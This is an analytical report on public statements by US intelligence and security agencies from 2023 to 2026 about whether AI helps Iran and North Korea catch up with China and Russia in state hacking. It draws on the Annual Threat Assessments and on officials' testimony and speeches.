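# What US intelligence and security agencies say in public about AI and foreign hacking

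## Who speaks for the US government, and what "closing the gap" would mean

Several US government agencies track foreign hackers, and since 2023 they have commented publicly on how artificial intelligence helps those hackers. Most of the comments concern China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and they appear in yearly reports to Congress, speeches, testimony and technical warnings to companies. This report covers cyber operations, which means breaking into, spying on, stealing from or disrupting computer systems. The agencies often discuss these alongside influence operations, which are covert efforts to sway opinion or politics, but being able to fake a news anchor with AI does not make a state able to break into a power company.

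Many people worry that AI will let weaker states such as Iran and North Korea catch up with China and Russia. Whether the agencies share that worry depends on which agency is speaking and what "catch up" means.

### The agencies and what each can know

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the US intelligence agencies, known together as the intelligence community, and publishes their joint assessments. It has the widest view, but relies largely on intelligence that other agencies collect.

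The National Security Agency (NSA), one of the main intelligence collectors, gathers foreign signals intelligence, meaning communications and other electronic signals. Its legal authorities limit this collection to international terrorists and foreign powers, organizations or persons. This access gives NSA some chance of learning which AI tools a foreign hacking unit's staff use and what they still cannot do. NSA also protects national security systems, with an initial focus on the companies that supply the military, and issues warnings about malicious cyber activity. In September 2023 it announced an AI Security Center.

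The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is civilian and defensive. In its strategic plan, CISA (2025) commits to protecting the networks of federal civilian agencies and to working with companies and with state and local governments to find threats before they become incidents. It therefore learns about attacks mostly from the victim's side. This helps it describe an attack but makes it hard to judge what AI contributed, since a phishing email from a language model looks much the same on the receiving server as one from a fluent human. CISA's capacity is also in some doubt. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, noted in *5 Reasons Why CISA Is Indispensable to America’s Cyber Defense* (2026) that a House committee had trimmed the agency's budget while directing it to sustain or expand nearly everything it does.

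The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates hacking as a criminal and national security matter. The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), issued by President Obama, divided the work on major incidents. It gave the FBI the lead on "threat response", which includes investigating at the victim's site, collecting evidence and establishing who did it. The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, took "asset response", which is technical help for victims in protecting and repairing their systems. ODNI took intelligence support, including the analysis of trends and of gaps in knowledge. Investigators can sometimes obtain evidence that network defenders cannot, such as a suspect's account records or a seized server. But they see the cases that reach them, which are not a fair sample of what a whole state can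 do.

A claim that one state is catching up with another compares two national programs over time. ODNI and NSA can attempt that comparison. An FBI case file or a CISA warning rarely provides more than a piece of evidence for it.

### How the agencies make and word the Annual Threat Assessment

The most authoritative public text is the Annual Threat Assessment, the unclassified report that gives Congress the intelligence agencies' agreed view of threats. A section of the U.S. Code headed "Annual reports on worldwide threats" requires the Director of National Intelligence to submit the report to the intelligence and armed services committees by the first Monday of each February. The Director must do so in coordination with the heads of the other intelligence agencies. The 2024 edition is dated February 5, that year's deadline. The 2025 and 2026 editions came out in March.

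Inside ODNI, a body of senior analysts called the National Intelligence Council prepares the text with the rest of the intelligence community. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) describes the result as an account of the most direct and serious threats "primarily during the next year". It uses information available up to March 14, 2026. Because of the one-year focus, analysts could firmly believe that AI will raise a weak hacking program to the level of a strong one over five years and still write little about it in this report.

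ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive for the whole intelligence community, also defines the terms analysts use for likelihood. "Unlikely" means a probability of 20 to 45 percent, "likely" and "probably" both mean 55 to 80 percent, "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent, and "almost certainly" means 95 to 99 percent. Confidence levels describe the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment, and analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

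The analysts committed themselves to a number when they wrote in 2026 that foreign hackers "almost certainly will continue" their activities. The scale does not include "may" or "could", so they committed themselves to very little when they wrote in 2025 that North Korea "may also expand" its cyber espionage.

The official percentages may not match what an agency means by "likely." A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, has written and edited thousands of assessments and recalled that only a tiny share used the official framework. By that account, analysts choose "likely" because the word fits, without a particular percentage in mind. The directive also exempts purely law enforcement information, and CISA is not a member of the intelligence community, so "likely" in an FBI or CISA warning may have only its everyday meaning.

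An assessment that agencies agree on can still show where they differ. The directive requires analysts to point out significant differences between agencies to readers, and the public text sometimes names the agency that holds a particular view. For example, ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) set out two hypotheses about the origin of COVID-19 and reported that the CIA had come to favor a research-related origin.

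### What silence is worth

The agencies may believe that AI helps Iran catch up even if they don't say so in an assessment.

The U.S. Code allows a classified annex, and a closed hearing immediately after the open one, where the agencies need to protect sources and methods. Judgments about a hacking unit's weaknesses are good candidates for classification, since publishing them could show the unit that someone is watching. The National Intelligence Council also ends its foreword each year by offering more information in a classified setting.

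A phrase can also drop out of a recurring report without anyone having withdrawn it. Under the analytic standards, such a report should note changes in judgment, but it need not confirm that unchanged judgments still hold. For example, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2024) called North Korea's hacking program "sophisticated and agile". The 2025 passage on North Korean hacking left those words out, and they returned in 2026. The omission is unlikely to mean that the program had become less capable for a year.

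A more relevant example is the 2026 report, whose section on cyber threats does not mention AI. On March 18, four days after the report's cut-off date, Director of National Intelligence Gabbard told the Senate Intelligence Committee that AI would likely accelerate those threats (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, 2026). She reminded viewers that her statement conveyed the intelligence community's assessment, not personal opinions. The community therefore held a view that the report's cyber section left out.

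Outside readers disagree about whether this restraint is a virtue. OODA Loop's opinion piece *Why Restraint Defines the 2026 Threat Assessment* argues that a consensus document should aim to be reliable, and so should not fill gaps in knowledge with speculation. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argues that the report understates cyber risks and leaves policymakers badly prepared. Both assume that the public text leaves things out.

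Still, silence can be some evidence of what the agencies think. The same standards tell analysts to present every judgment that would be useful to their readers and not to avoid difficult ones for fear of being wrong. The law reserves the classified annex for protecting sources and methods, so the agencies may not put a judgment there just because it is awkward or uncertain. If they firmly believed that AI was changing how states rank as hackers, they could probably say so in a general sentence without exposing anyone. If they didn't say so year after year, that would be weak evidence that they don't hold this view, or don't hold it firmly.

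### Three claims that sound alike

Discussions of AI and hacking run together three claims that need different evidence.

*Speeding up* is the claim that AI makes attackers faster or more productive, whatever their starting level. *Lowering the barrier* is the claim that AI lets less skilled people or groups do things they could not do before. *Closing the gap* is the claim that AI narrows the difference in hacking capability between weaker and stronger states.

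An example with invented numbers shows how far apart they are. One state runs 100 cyber operations a year and another runs 10.

| Invented case | Stronger state | Weaker state | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 10 | 10 to 1 | 90 |
| AI doubles the output of both | 200 | 20 | 10 to 1 | 180 |
| AI supplies a skill that only the weaker state lacked | 100 | 40 | 2.5 to 1 | 60 |
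| AI doubles the stronger state's output and quadruples the weaker state's | 200 | 40 | 5 to 1 | 160 |

If AI doubles the number of operations each state runs, the ratio stays at ten to one and the difference grows from 90 to 180. The weaker state's victims face twice as many attacks, but the weaker state has not closed the gap.

Now suppose the weaker state was held back by the lack of one skill, such as writing convincing English, which the stronger state already had in plenty. If AI supplies that skill, the weaker state goes from 10 operations to 40, the stronger state gains nothing, and the gap shrinks by either measure.

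In the last row, the two measures conflict, because the ratio has halved while the difference has grown by more than three quarters. This case is perhaps the most realistic, since a tool that helps the weak will usually help the strong too. One official could truthfully say that the gap was closing and another that it was widening, so anyone who makes either claim should say which measure they mean.

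Lowering the barrier to hacking does not necessarily close the gap either. If a criminal gang that could run no operations now runs five, the barrier has fallen, but the gap between the two states has not changed. The gap could even widen if the stronger state has more engineers and computing power to use with the same tools. Counting operations is also a crude measure, because one undetected foothold in a power grid may matter more than a thousand phishing emails.

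A single case can support the claim that AI speeds hackers up, if it shows them doing in an hour what used to take them a day. It can also support the claim that AI lowers the barrier to hacking, if it shows that the culprit lacked the skill beforehand. But no single case can establish that the gap between a weaker state and a stronger one is closing, because that requires comparing both states before and after AI came into use.

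US analysts make these claims explicitly about other subjects. In its section on space, the U.S. Intelligence Community wrote in 2026 of "lower barriers to entry", and explained that cheaper launches and satellites had let more states and nonstate groups develop space capabilities or exploit those of others. Both the 2024 and 2025 assessments described China's military as improving its satellites to "close the perceived gap" with the US military. Because the same documents cover hacking, the absence of such language from their passages on hacking is a little more telling. A search for the word "gap" also finds unrelated claims, such as ODNI's 2025 statement that North Korea might use cyber espionage to "fill gaps" in its weapons programs.

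### Where the four states stand apart from AI

The assessments do not explicitly rank foreign hackers, but their descriptions suggest that China comes first. All three editions from 2024 to 2026 call it the "most active and persistent" cyber threat to US networks. In 2025 ODNI pointed to China's advance footholds in critical infrastructure (the Volt Typhoon campaign) and its compromise of US telecommunications (Salt Typhoon). The same report says Russia's "unique strength" is its practical experience of combining cyber attacks with military action in wartime. In 2024 the U.S. Intelligence Community described Iran as aggressive and "opportunistic", willing to target countries with stronger cyber capabilities than its own. By 2026 the analysts were less impressed with Iran's results. They credited it with successes against poorly defended targets and weaker opponents such as Albania, but noted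 that during the 12-Day War of 2025 it had struggled both to defend itself against Israeli cyber attacks and to respond in kind. North Korea is skilled, and much of its hacking aims at theft. Gabbard told senators that it probably stole $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025.

North Korea is poor and isolated, but it is not a clear case of a weak state catching up. Analysts have called its hacking "sophisticated and agile", and in 2024 they added that its cyber forces had "matured" and were fully capable of achieving a variety of strategic objectives. Some of its success does not depend on advanced code. The U.S. Intelligence Community reported in 2026 that North Korea places IT workers with false credentials inside unwitting companies, and that its growing use of these insiders threatens even targets with stronger defenses. AI might make that scheme easier to run, but it would be improving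 something North Korea already does well. Iran is a better place to look for a gap that AI could close, because its results have fallen short of its intentions.

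## The Annual Threat Assessments from 2023 to 2026

In the four editions of the Annual Threat Assessment from 2023 to 2026, none of the passages on Iranian or North Korean hacking mentions AI. Those passages would be the obvious place for the intelligence agencies to tell Congress that AI was helping either country catch up in hacking. Each edition discusses AI elsewhere, and from 2024 on the reports connect it with hacking, but only in passing, and it is not certain that the 2025 remark is about hacking.

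| Edition | Main places where AI appears | What the analysts wrote about AI and hacking | AI in the Iran and North Korea cyber passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Technology section | No direct link | None |
| 2024 | Technology section; influence operations; repression of critics abroad | "AI-generated computer viruses" are a possible unintended consequence of AI | None |
| 2025 | Technology and influence passages on China and Russia | China's military "probably plans" to use language models to "enable attack networks", among other things | None |
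| 2026 | A section of its own | AI could "influence offensive and defensive cyber operations" | None |

### 2023: a shortcut that money can buy

The 2023 edition uses information available up to January 18, seven weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the analysts had little time to see what hackers would do with it. In the section "Developments in Technology", the U.S. Intelligence Community warned that AI and biotechnology were spreading faster than companies and governments could shape norms or prevent dangerous outcomes. It added that the combination of powerful computers, big data and machine learning could have "broad yet unidentified consequences".

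The same section comes much closer to saying that weaker states are catching up when it describes foreign intelligence services adopting cutting-edge technologies. It lists these as advanced cyber tools, unmanned systems and surveillance equipment, and says that much of this was available commercially, which gave "a shortcut for previously unsophisticated services to become legitimate threats". AI is not on the list, although the section opens with it.

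Commercial spyware is probably the best example of such a shortcut. The next section of the report put that industry at $12 billion and described its products as tools for hacking phones and other devices. A government that buys spyware doesn't need engineers who can find flaws in a phone's software, because the seller has already found them. Spyware was already lowering the barrier to hacking before anyone had a useful language model.

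The analysts probably weren't thinking of Iran or North Korea either. They named no countries, and they already considered North Korea's cyber forces mature in 2023. They wrote that North Korea had the expertise to cause temporary, limited disruptions to some critical infrastructure, and that it had stolen a record $625 million from a Singapore-based blockchain company in 2022. They also mentioned its "advanced social engineering techniques", meaning ways of tricking people into giving up access. Language models are good at writing the deceptive messages used for this, but North Korea had evidently managed without them.

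The analysts did report a change in Iran's behavior. Its recent attacks on Israeli targets showed that it was more willing than before to attack countries with stronger capabilities. This greater willingness to take risks doesn't imply that Iran had become better at hacking.

### 2024: computer viruses, and a remark about elections

A year later, the Annual Threat Assessment gave AI more space. In a section on disruptive technology, the U.S. Intelligence Community wrote that AI was moving into its "industrial age", with large economic effects and "unintended consequences" ranging from deepfakes and misinformation to AI-generated computer viruses and new chemical weapons.

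This is the first passage in the series to link AI directly to hacking, but it names no country and gives no likelihood. The word "unintended" is also an odd way to describe state hacking, since a virus that an Iranian unit built with AI would be intended. The phrase reads more like a general worry about where the technology might lead.

When the Annual Threat Assessments linked generative AI to particular states, they mostly discussed influence. They said that China was experimenting with it in influence operations, and that Russia might use it to reach Western audiences and was working on deepfakes good enough to fool experts. They also said that governments were likely to exploit generative AI over the next several years to repress critics living abroad. The closest they came to discussing espionage was a statement that China was rapidly improving its AI and data analysis for intelligence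 operations. Those improvements could make stolen data more useful to China, but the statement doesn't mean that AI helped to steal it.

According to the Iran passage, the Iranian hackers who interfered in the 2020 US election had since developed new techniques that combined cyber and influence capabilities. The passage does not attribute any of this to AI, although it would have been a natural place to mention AI.

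At a hearing on the assessment in March 2024, Brett Holmgren, then the assistant secretary of state for intelligence and research, said that generative AI would "essentially lower the barrier for actors, state and non-state, with fewer resources" to interfere in elections. His remark was about persuasion, so it doesn't supply the statement missing from the written reports, that AI helps states with fewer resources to hack. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) quotes his sentence in full, along with two other remarks from the hearing that were also about persuasion. CIA Director William Burns spoke of AI-generated videos meant to inspire lone attackers, and Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, spoke of Russia's use of AI in its influence efforts in Ukraine.

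Holmgren's point doesn't apply very well to hacking. An influence operation's product is text or video, so a model that writes fluent English supplies most of what a poor state was missing. Hackers with a convincing email still have to get a foothold, move through the network to the systems they care about, and avoid being noticed. AI may help with those steps too, but Holmgren did not claim that.

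The remark shows that a senior intelligence official was willing to say in public that AI helps poorer states in at least one field. Caution alone is therefore a slightly less plausible explanation for the silence about hacking.

### 2025: Chinese plans and Russian help

Only one sentence in these passages, from the 2025 edition, might connect AI with hacking by a named state. In it, the U.S. Intelligence Community wrote that China's military "probably plans" to use large language models to generate deceptive information, create fake news, imitate personas and "enable attack networks".

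That last phrase could refer to the computers and accounts that hackers use to mount an attack. But the other three items on the list are all forms of deception, so the analysts may have meant networks of fake personas that attack an opponent's reputation. "Probably" also applies here to a plan, not to anything China had already done.

If the phrase does refer to hacking, the sentence would be about China, which was already ahead. AI that improves China's hacking would widen its lead over Iran and North Korea unless they gained at least as much from it, and the analysts did not suggest that they would.

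The report described Russia as using "nascent" AI applications, including deepfakes and anti-drone equipment. Russian chipmakers had mastered production only down to the 65-nanometer level, far behind the world's leaders, and Russia was seeking help from China and other partners. The report did not connect Russia's AI with its hacking.

The analysts gave a different reason for expecting Iranian hacking to improve. Guidance from Iran's leaders had encouraged its hackers to be more aggressive in developing the means for cyber attacks. In a later section on cooperation between US adversaries, the analysts added that Russia had offered Iran technical support to advance its weapons, intelligence and cyber capabilities in exchange for military supplies such as drones.

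So the 2025 report does describe a way for a weaker hacking state to learn from a stronger one without AI. An experienced partner can pass on working tools and teach people how to use them. But the report mentions only an offer from Russia, not whether Russia followed through. In its written statement for the 2026 Senate hearing, ODNI (2026) described Iran as frustrated that support from Russia, China and North Korea during its two recent wars had been "very limited to non-existent". That passage concerns wartime support in general, so it doesn't rule out some quiet training for Iranian hackers, but it suggests that Russia gave Iran little help overall.

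### 2026: AI gets a section of its own

By 2026 AI had its own section near the front of the report, and Defense One noted that analysts treated AI far more prominently than in the previous two years. Only one clause in that section concerns hacking. In it, the U.S. Intelligence Community wrote that AI has the potential to "influence offensive and defensive cyber operations". The clause is compatible with almost any view of how AI will change hacking, because it covers both attack and defense and doesn't specify how AI would influence either.

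The report's cyber section does not mention AI, though some of what it describes could easily involve it. For example, it says that ransomware groups, which lock or steal data and demand payment, were shifting to faster and more frequent attacks, but it gives no cause for the shift.

The 2026 Annual Threat Assessment's descriptions of the four states suggest that the gap in their capabilities was still wide. It credits China and Russia with "premier" attack capabilities and with continuing research to improve them. It describes Iran's record as mixed, and its proxies and sympathizers abroad as likely to be less technically advanced. It also reports that a group linked to Iran claimed to have attacked a US medical technology company on March 11, erasing 200,000 systems and taking 50 terabytes of data. If the group's numbers are accurate, Iran-linked hackers can do serious damage to a private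 company. The assessment does not mention AI in connection with the attack.

The analysts also called China the most capable competitor to the United States in AI, citing its talent, data and government funding. If leadership in AI carries over into hacking, it should mainly benefit China, which was already ahead. A decent counterargument is that hackers don't need to build a model to use one, and a good model that anyone can download is available in Iran as well as in China. The report does not discuss either possibility.

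Gabbard's Senate testimony went further than the report. She said AI would likely accelerate cyber threats from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and ransomware groups, and that both cyber operators and defenders would use AI tools "to improve their speed and effectiveness".

This is the clearest statement about AI and hacking in the four years of assessments and testimony discussed here, and it is a claim that AI speeds hacking up. Gabbard applied the same verb to every attacker on the list, so the statement gives no reason to think that Iran gains more than China does. "Effectiveness" is slightly broader than "speed", since it might include doing things that were previously impossible, but she used it for both attackers and defenders. Her statement is compatible with the gap shrinking, growing or staying the same.

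ODNI released the report on the day she testified, according to ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). Neither text explains why only her remarks connect AI with those threats.

### The August 2025 extortion operation

Gabbard gave only one example of AI in hacking. She said that in August 2025 "cyber actors" used an AI tool in a data extortion operation, in which attackers steal data and demand money to keep it private. The victims included government and health organizations, emergency services and religious institutions.

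Defense One reported this as a "China-run" operation, but neither version of Gabbard's statement supports that. She did not mention China in connection with the case when she spoke, and ODNI's written statement also refers only to "cyber actors".

The details match a case in an August 2025 threat intelligence report from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Anthropic described a cybercriminal who had used Claude Code, its tool for writing and running software, against at least 17 organizations. The victims were the same unusual mix of health care, emergency services, government and religious bodies. The criminal used the tool to look for targets, collect passwords and get into networks, and to help decide which data to steal and how to word the demands. Anthropic did not attribute the operation to China or any other government.

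The case is decent evidence that AI lets one criminal do work that used to take a team, but it provides very little evidence about how states compare. Even if Defense One were right about China, the case would show AI helping the most active hacking state of the four, which is the opposite of a weaker state catching up.

### What critics found missing in 2026

Much of the outside criticism of the 2026 report concerns what the analysts left out. In The National Interest, Mark Montgomery and Johanna Yang of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies praised the technology section for treating AI and quantum computing as "force multipliers" for adversaries, but complained that the report hedges on specific cyber operations already under way. The praise seems generous, since the AI section has one clause on hacking, which applies equally to defense.

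*2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, a paper from the Bloomsbury Intelligence and Security Institute (BISI), a British think tank, similarly objects that the US report does not explicitly mention China's most consequential intrusions into critical infrastructure. The 2025 edition named Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, but the 2026 cyber section names neither. Without named campaigns, readers have less evidence for judging whether the gap between China and the others has changed.

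Critics writing on longform.social object that the analysts did not explain how Iran, with its conventional forces badly damaged, might turn its network of allies into a more decentralized threat based on hacking. This is probably the omission most relevant to the question of catching up. A state that has lost much of its military power has a strong reason to look for cheap substitutes, and AI-assisted hacking is an obvious one. The critics don't show that Iran is doing this, only that the public report leaves the question open.

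Defense One also noted that the report did not meaningfully discuss AI in disinformation and election interference. Most of the 2024 statements linking AI to particular states were about those subjects, including Holmgren's remark about actors with fewer resources. So although AI became more prominent in the report, the one public argument that it helps weaker states disappeared.

### How the British did it

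In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which sorts attackers into three groups by skill and resources and rates how much AI would help each group with each stage of an attack. The American assessments contain no comparison of this kind. The top group is highly capable states. The middle group is other capable states, organized criminals, and companies that sell hacking tools to governments. The bottom group is less skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals and activists.

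The NCSC expected the least skilled group to gain the most in phishing, though from a low base. It also judged that the more sophisticated uses of AI would be largely restricted to attackers with good training data, expertise and money. A state in the middle group could extend its lead over amateurs and still fall further behind the best-resourced states.

In its May 2025 update, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, the NCSC put more weight on the spread of tools and expected a wider range of states and other groups to get access to AI-enabled hacking. It also warned of a growing divide between computer systems whose defenses keep up with AI and those whose defenses do not. It did not predict that weaker states would catch up with stronger ones.

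The British ratings cover types of attacker, so readers still have to decide which type fits Iran and North Korea. But the ratings show that an intelligence agency can publish a general view on who gains most from AI, so secrecy is a poor explanation for why the Annual Threat Assessment doesn't include one.

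## What NSA, CISA and FBI officials have said

Individual officials have said more about AI and hacking than the Annual Threat Assessments have. They mostly say that AI makes hackers faster, and several add that it makes hacking easier for people with less skill. None of the officials in the table said that AI was helping weaker states catch up with stronger ones. Only one named Iran and North Korea as users of AI for hacking, and she works at the Pentagon, not at NSA, CISA or the FBI.

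| Official and office | Date and venue | Kind of claim | Iran or North Korea named as using AI to hack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rob Joyce, NSA cybersecurity director | Spring 2023, CSIS and the RSA Conference | Speeding up | No |
| Jen Easterly, CISA director | 2023, press remarks | General warning | No |
| Rob Joyce | January 9, 2024, Fordham University | Speeding up; lowering the barrier | No |
| James Smith, head of the FBI's New York office | January 9, 2024, Fordham University | Lowering the barrier | No |
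| Jen Easterly | January 15, 2025, Foundation for Defense of Democracies | About influence, not hacking | No |
| Brett Leatherman, head of the FBI's Cyber Division | October 30, 2025, Palo Alto Networks conference | Lowering the barrier for criminals; speeding up for China | No |
| Katherine Sutton, Pentagon cyber policy chief | April 21, 2026, House Armed Services Committee | Speeding up | Yes, both |
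| Jason Bilnoski, FBI Cyber Division | September 8, 2026, Billington summit | Speeding up | No |
| Sean Cairncross, National Cyber Director | September 10, 2026, Billington summit | General warning | No |

### Rob Joyce at NSA

Joyce had spent 34 years at NSA when he discussed ChatGPT at CSIS, a Washington think tank, in spring 2023. In CSIS's transcript, *A Conversation on Cybersecurity with NSA’s Rob Joyce*, he tried to calm people down a little. He expected AI to make hackers who used it "better or faster" and to write believable English for foreign hackers. He did not expect it to automate all attacks within a year, or to find every unknown flaw in a piece of software on request.

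At the RSA Conference, a security industry event in San Francisco, he said AI would reduce attackers' "cycle time" and "dwell time", according to InformationWeek's *NSA Gives Assessment of Cyber Threats from Russia, China, and AI*. Roughly, cycle time is how long a round of an attack takes, and dwell time is how long the attacker stays inside the victim's network.

All of these uses of AI speed up hackers' work, with the possible exception of help with English. But most Chinese hackers aren't native English speakers either, and Joyce didn't suggest that China had already solved the language problem another way.

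He did mention Iran and North Korea at CSIS, as two of the "big four nations" whose hackers rent or hijack servers abroad to hide their location. He also mentioned a tampered update to the 3CX business phone system, which security companies had blamed on North Koreans. Neither remark was about AI. SC Media reported that he expected "China and others" to try to steal American AI models, but that remark was about China catching up with the United States in AI.

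At a conference at Fordham University on January 9, 2024, Joyce first claimed that AI was lowering the barrier to hacking. Fordham Now, the university's news site, quotes him as saying that "less capable people" were using AI to guide their hacking and improve the technical side of it. ABI's *AI Advances Risk Facilitating Cyber Crime, Top U.S. Officials Say*, a summary of a Reuters report, gives a slightly stronger version of the claim, that these people could not have carried out the operations themselves without AI. James Smith of the FBI said at the same conference that the bureau was already seeing more intrusions because AI had lowered the technical barriers.

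Joyce also cautioned that AI "isn’t the super tool that can make someone who’s incompetent actually capable", according to ITPro's *NSA* (2024). The two remarks are consistent if AI helps people who already know something about hacking the most and complete beginners only a little. Iran's state hackers aren't beginners, so they could well benefit. But Joyce compared people rather than countries, and every country's hacking units have weaker and stronger staff.

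### Did Joyce say that AI was helping Chinese hackers?

TechRadar's *AI is helping China-backed hackers* (2024) reported Joyce as saying that AI was helping Chinese groups get past firewalls. This is probably a misreading of the Fordham talk.

According to Fordham Now, Joyce used China as an example of how AI helps the defense. Chinese hackers targeting American pipelines and transportation systems exploited flaws to take over accounts or create new ones that looked authorized, instead of using ordinary malware that antivirus software might have flagged. Machine learning helped NSA find the hackers because those accounts "don’t behave like the normal business operators".

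TechRadar quoted the same explanation and acknowledged that there were no specific examples of recent attacks involving AI. It also quoted Joyce as saying he saw "intelligence operators" and criminals on the big AI platforms. So he said that state hackers were using AI, but he didn't name the states in that quotation. None of these accounts of the talk quotes him naming Iran or North Korea.

Five weeks later, Microsoft named the countries. It said it had caught US adversaries using or trying to use generative AI for hacking, "chiefly Iran and North Korea" and to a lesser extent Russia and China, as Bajak (2024) reported for the Associated Press. This gives only limited support to the claim that AI helps weaker states most, because Microsoft could count only the users it caught on its own and OpenAI's products, and Chinese hackers may have used other models or hidden better. Officials who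 avoided naming the countries after February 2024 were withholding little that Microsoft hadn't already made public.

After leaving the government, Joyce said in an interview with The Cipher Brief, *Former NSA Director of Cybersecurity on Transformative Power of AI* (2024), that AI would "make everyone better", attackers and defenders alike, and that defenders had the advantage. He also said that AI could not yet find zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a software maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed.

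That last judgment is now out of date. CyberScoop's *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries* reports that by September 2026 Colleen Ferranti, an FBI cyber official, was telling companies that patching their software once a quarter was no longer enough, because AI models were finding flaws so quickly.

This could greatly affect the gap between states. Finding zero-days has traditionally taken rare skill or a lot of money, and China has plenty of both. If AI makes zero-days cheaper and easier to find, Iran might benefit more than China because it has had fewer of them. But a state still has to get access to a good enough model and turn the flaw into a working operation, and China may be better at both. Ferranti drew only the practical conclusion that companies should patch continuously.

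### Jen Easterly and CISA's budget

In 2023 Jen Easterly, then director of CISA, described generative AI and Chinese cyber aggression as the defining threats of the moment. She added, "that’s why continuing to resource our budget is so incredibly important". The Biden administration had just proposed $3.1 billion for CISA, an increase of $145 million, according to ExecutiveGov's *Jen Easterly Warns Against Generative AI Threats, China Cyber Aggression*.

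Easterly mentioned AI and China together but did not say that China was hacking with AI. As evidence for worrying about AI, she cited an open statement in which hundreds of experts warned of a risk of human extinction. That statement is not evidence about Chinese or Iranian hackers.

She connected AI with particular states in January 2025, shortly before leaving office, but she was talking about foreign influence around the 2024 election. She said in FDD's *Infrastructure Security in the Cyber Age* (2025) that some of that activity was "inflamed by artificial intelligence", but attributed most of it to the existing capabilities of sophisticated adversaries, Russia in particular but also Iran and China. On hacking, she called China the most persistent and serious threat. She again asked for money, this time for data sharing and hiring.

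An agency head who is asking for a bigger budget has a reason to make threats sound large and to talk about whichever threat is in the news, so it makes sense to discount Easterly's emphasis and timing. There is less reason to discount claims that other people can check. She said in 2025 that CISA's own teams had found Chinese hackers in critical infrastructure and helped companies remove them, and those companies would know if that were false.

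A statement can also be more believable when it runs against the official's interests. Joyce's view that AI favored defenders in the near term was not an obvious way to raise alarm, although it reflected well on NSA's own use of AI. The FBI's Bilnoski said in 2026 that basic security measures would still stop AI-assisted attacks. That claim is a poor argument for an expensive new program, though it puts some of the responsibility on victims.

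The same reasoning applies to what officials haven't said. Saying that Iran is catching up with China would help them in a budget hearing, because it implies that the US faces more first-rate enemies than before. They apparently haven't said it despite that motive, so their silence is slightly better evidence against the claim than the silence of cautious analysts. I wouldn't put much weight on this, because "AI makes every attacker faster" would help them nearly as much and is much easier to defend.

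### Brett Leatherman on "mid-tier actors"

On October 30, 2025, Brett Leatherman, head of the FBI's Cyber Division, came closest to saying that AI is closing the gap. He said AI lets "mid-tier actors" scale up, so that many cybercriminal groups "now have nation-state-type capabilities that they would not otherwise have". Nextgov's *AI has leveled the field between cybercriminals and nation-state hackers* (2025) took this to mean that criminals were on near-equal footing with powers like China and Russia.

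Leatherman's quoted words are weaker than that. "Nation-state-type capabilities" could mean the ability to do some of what a government unit does, and governments vary widely in what they can do. A gang as capable as a weak state's hackers has nation-state capabilities but is still far behind China. FedTech's *Federal Cyber Leaders Call for Unified, Action-Oriented Defense Against AI-Accelerated Threats* (2025) reported the same talk more cautiously, saying mid-tier criminals could "approximate" what states can do.

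There is some case for extending the argument to Iran. Britain's NCSC put organized criminals in the same middle group as less capable states, so a tool that makes one more capable might do the same for the other. Criminals and state hackers also overlap. Joyce said at CSIS that some people hack for a government by day and commit crimes by night, and Bryan Vorndran, another FBI assistant director for cyber, told reporters that it was very difficult to see where one threat stops and the other starts, according to SC Media. A state that uses criminals as proxies would benefit if those criminals got better at hacking.

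But Leatherman also said of AI that the Chinese Communist Party "really is leveraging it to scale their operations right now". He didn't say whether mid-tier or top-tier hackers were improving faster. His remarks support the view that AI lowers the barrier for criminals and speeds up China's operations.

Christopher Wray, a former FBI director, gave a reason to expect the most capable states to improve faster. He called AI "perfectly suited" to help China profit from its past misconduct, according to The Record. Building models takes cutting-edge innovation and a great deal of data, and US officials say that China has been stealing both for years. By this argument, successful hacking in the past helps a country build better AI now, which puts states that stole less at a disadvantage. That disadvantage matters less to states that only want to use someone else's model.

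Leatherman's remarks deserve a little skepticism because he spoke at a conference hosted by Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, and argued there that the FBI must "meaningfully adopt" AI itself. He also admitted that the bureau was "trying to catch up in many ways", partly because it has to protect sensitive data. The admission is probably true, since people don't usually volunteer that their own agency is behind, though it also helps the case for more resources.

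### 2026: one official names all four states

Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for cyber policy, was the official who named Iran and North Korea. On April 21, 2026, a month after Gabbard's testimony to the Senate, she told the House Armed Services Committee that hackers in all four states were "operationalizing AI for cyber". Her written testimony is *Statement of Ms. Katherine Sutton* (Sutton, 2026).

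She attributed this to "industry threat analysis" and cited a Google report that hackers were using its Gemini models at every stage of an operation. A senior defense official thus considered the companies' findings good enough to repeat to Congress, but her statement doesn't show what US intelligence agencies had found themselves.

Sutton's most specific claim was about North Korea's IT-worker scheme. She said the country "has successfully leveraged AI to create convincing fake identities" and had used them to get past security at Western companies. The claim deserves to be taken seriously because it describes AI helping one of the supposedly weaker states get into real networks. But Sutton didn't say how many more workers North Korea could place with AI than without it. Her passage on Iran described proxies, front companies and many simultaneous campaigns, but didn't mention AI.

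Elsewhere she leaned toward the view that AI helps the strong more than the weak. She argued that countries that adopt AI first will gain advantages over those that follow quickly. She expected China to combine AI with its talent and its control over its technology companies to "accelerate and scale" its operations. She did say that criminals renting ransomware from other criminals had "lowered the barrier to entry", but that business doesn't depend on AI.

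Sutton also had an interest, since she was urging Congress to support rapid military adoption of AI. That gave her a reason to stress how quickly adversaries were adopting it, but less reason to invent the North Korean fake identities, which are an odd example to choose when arguing for AI in military hacking.

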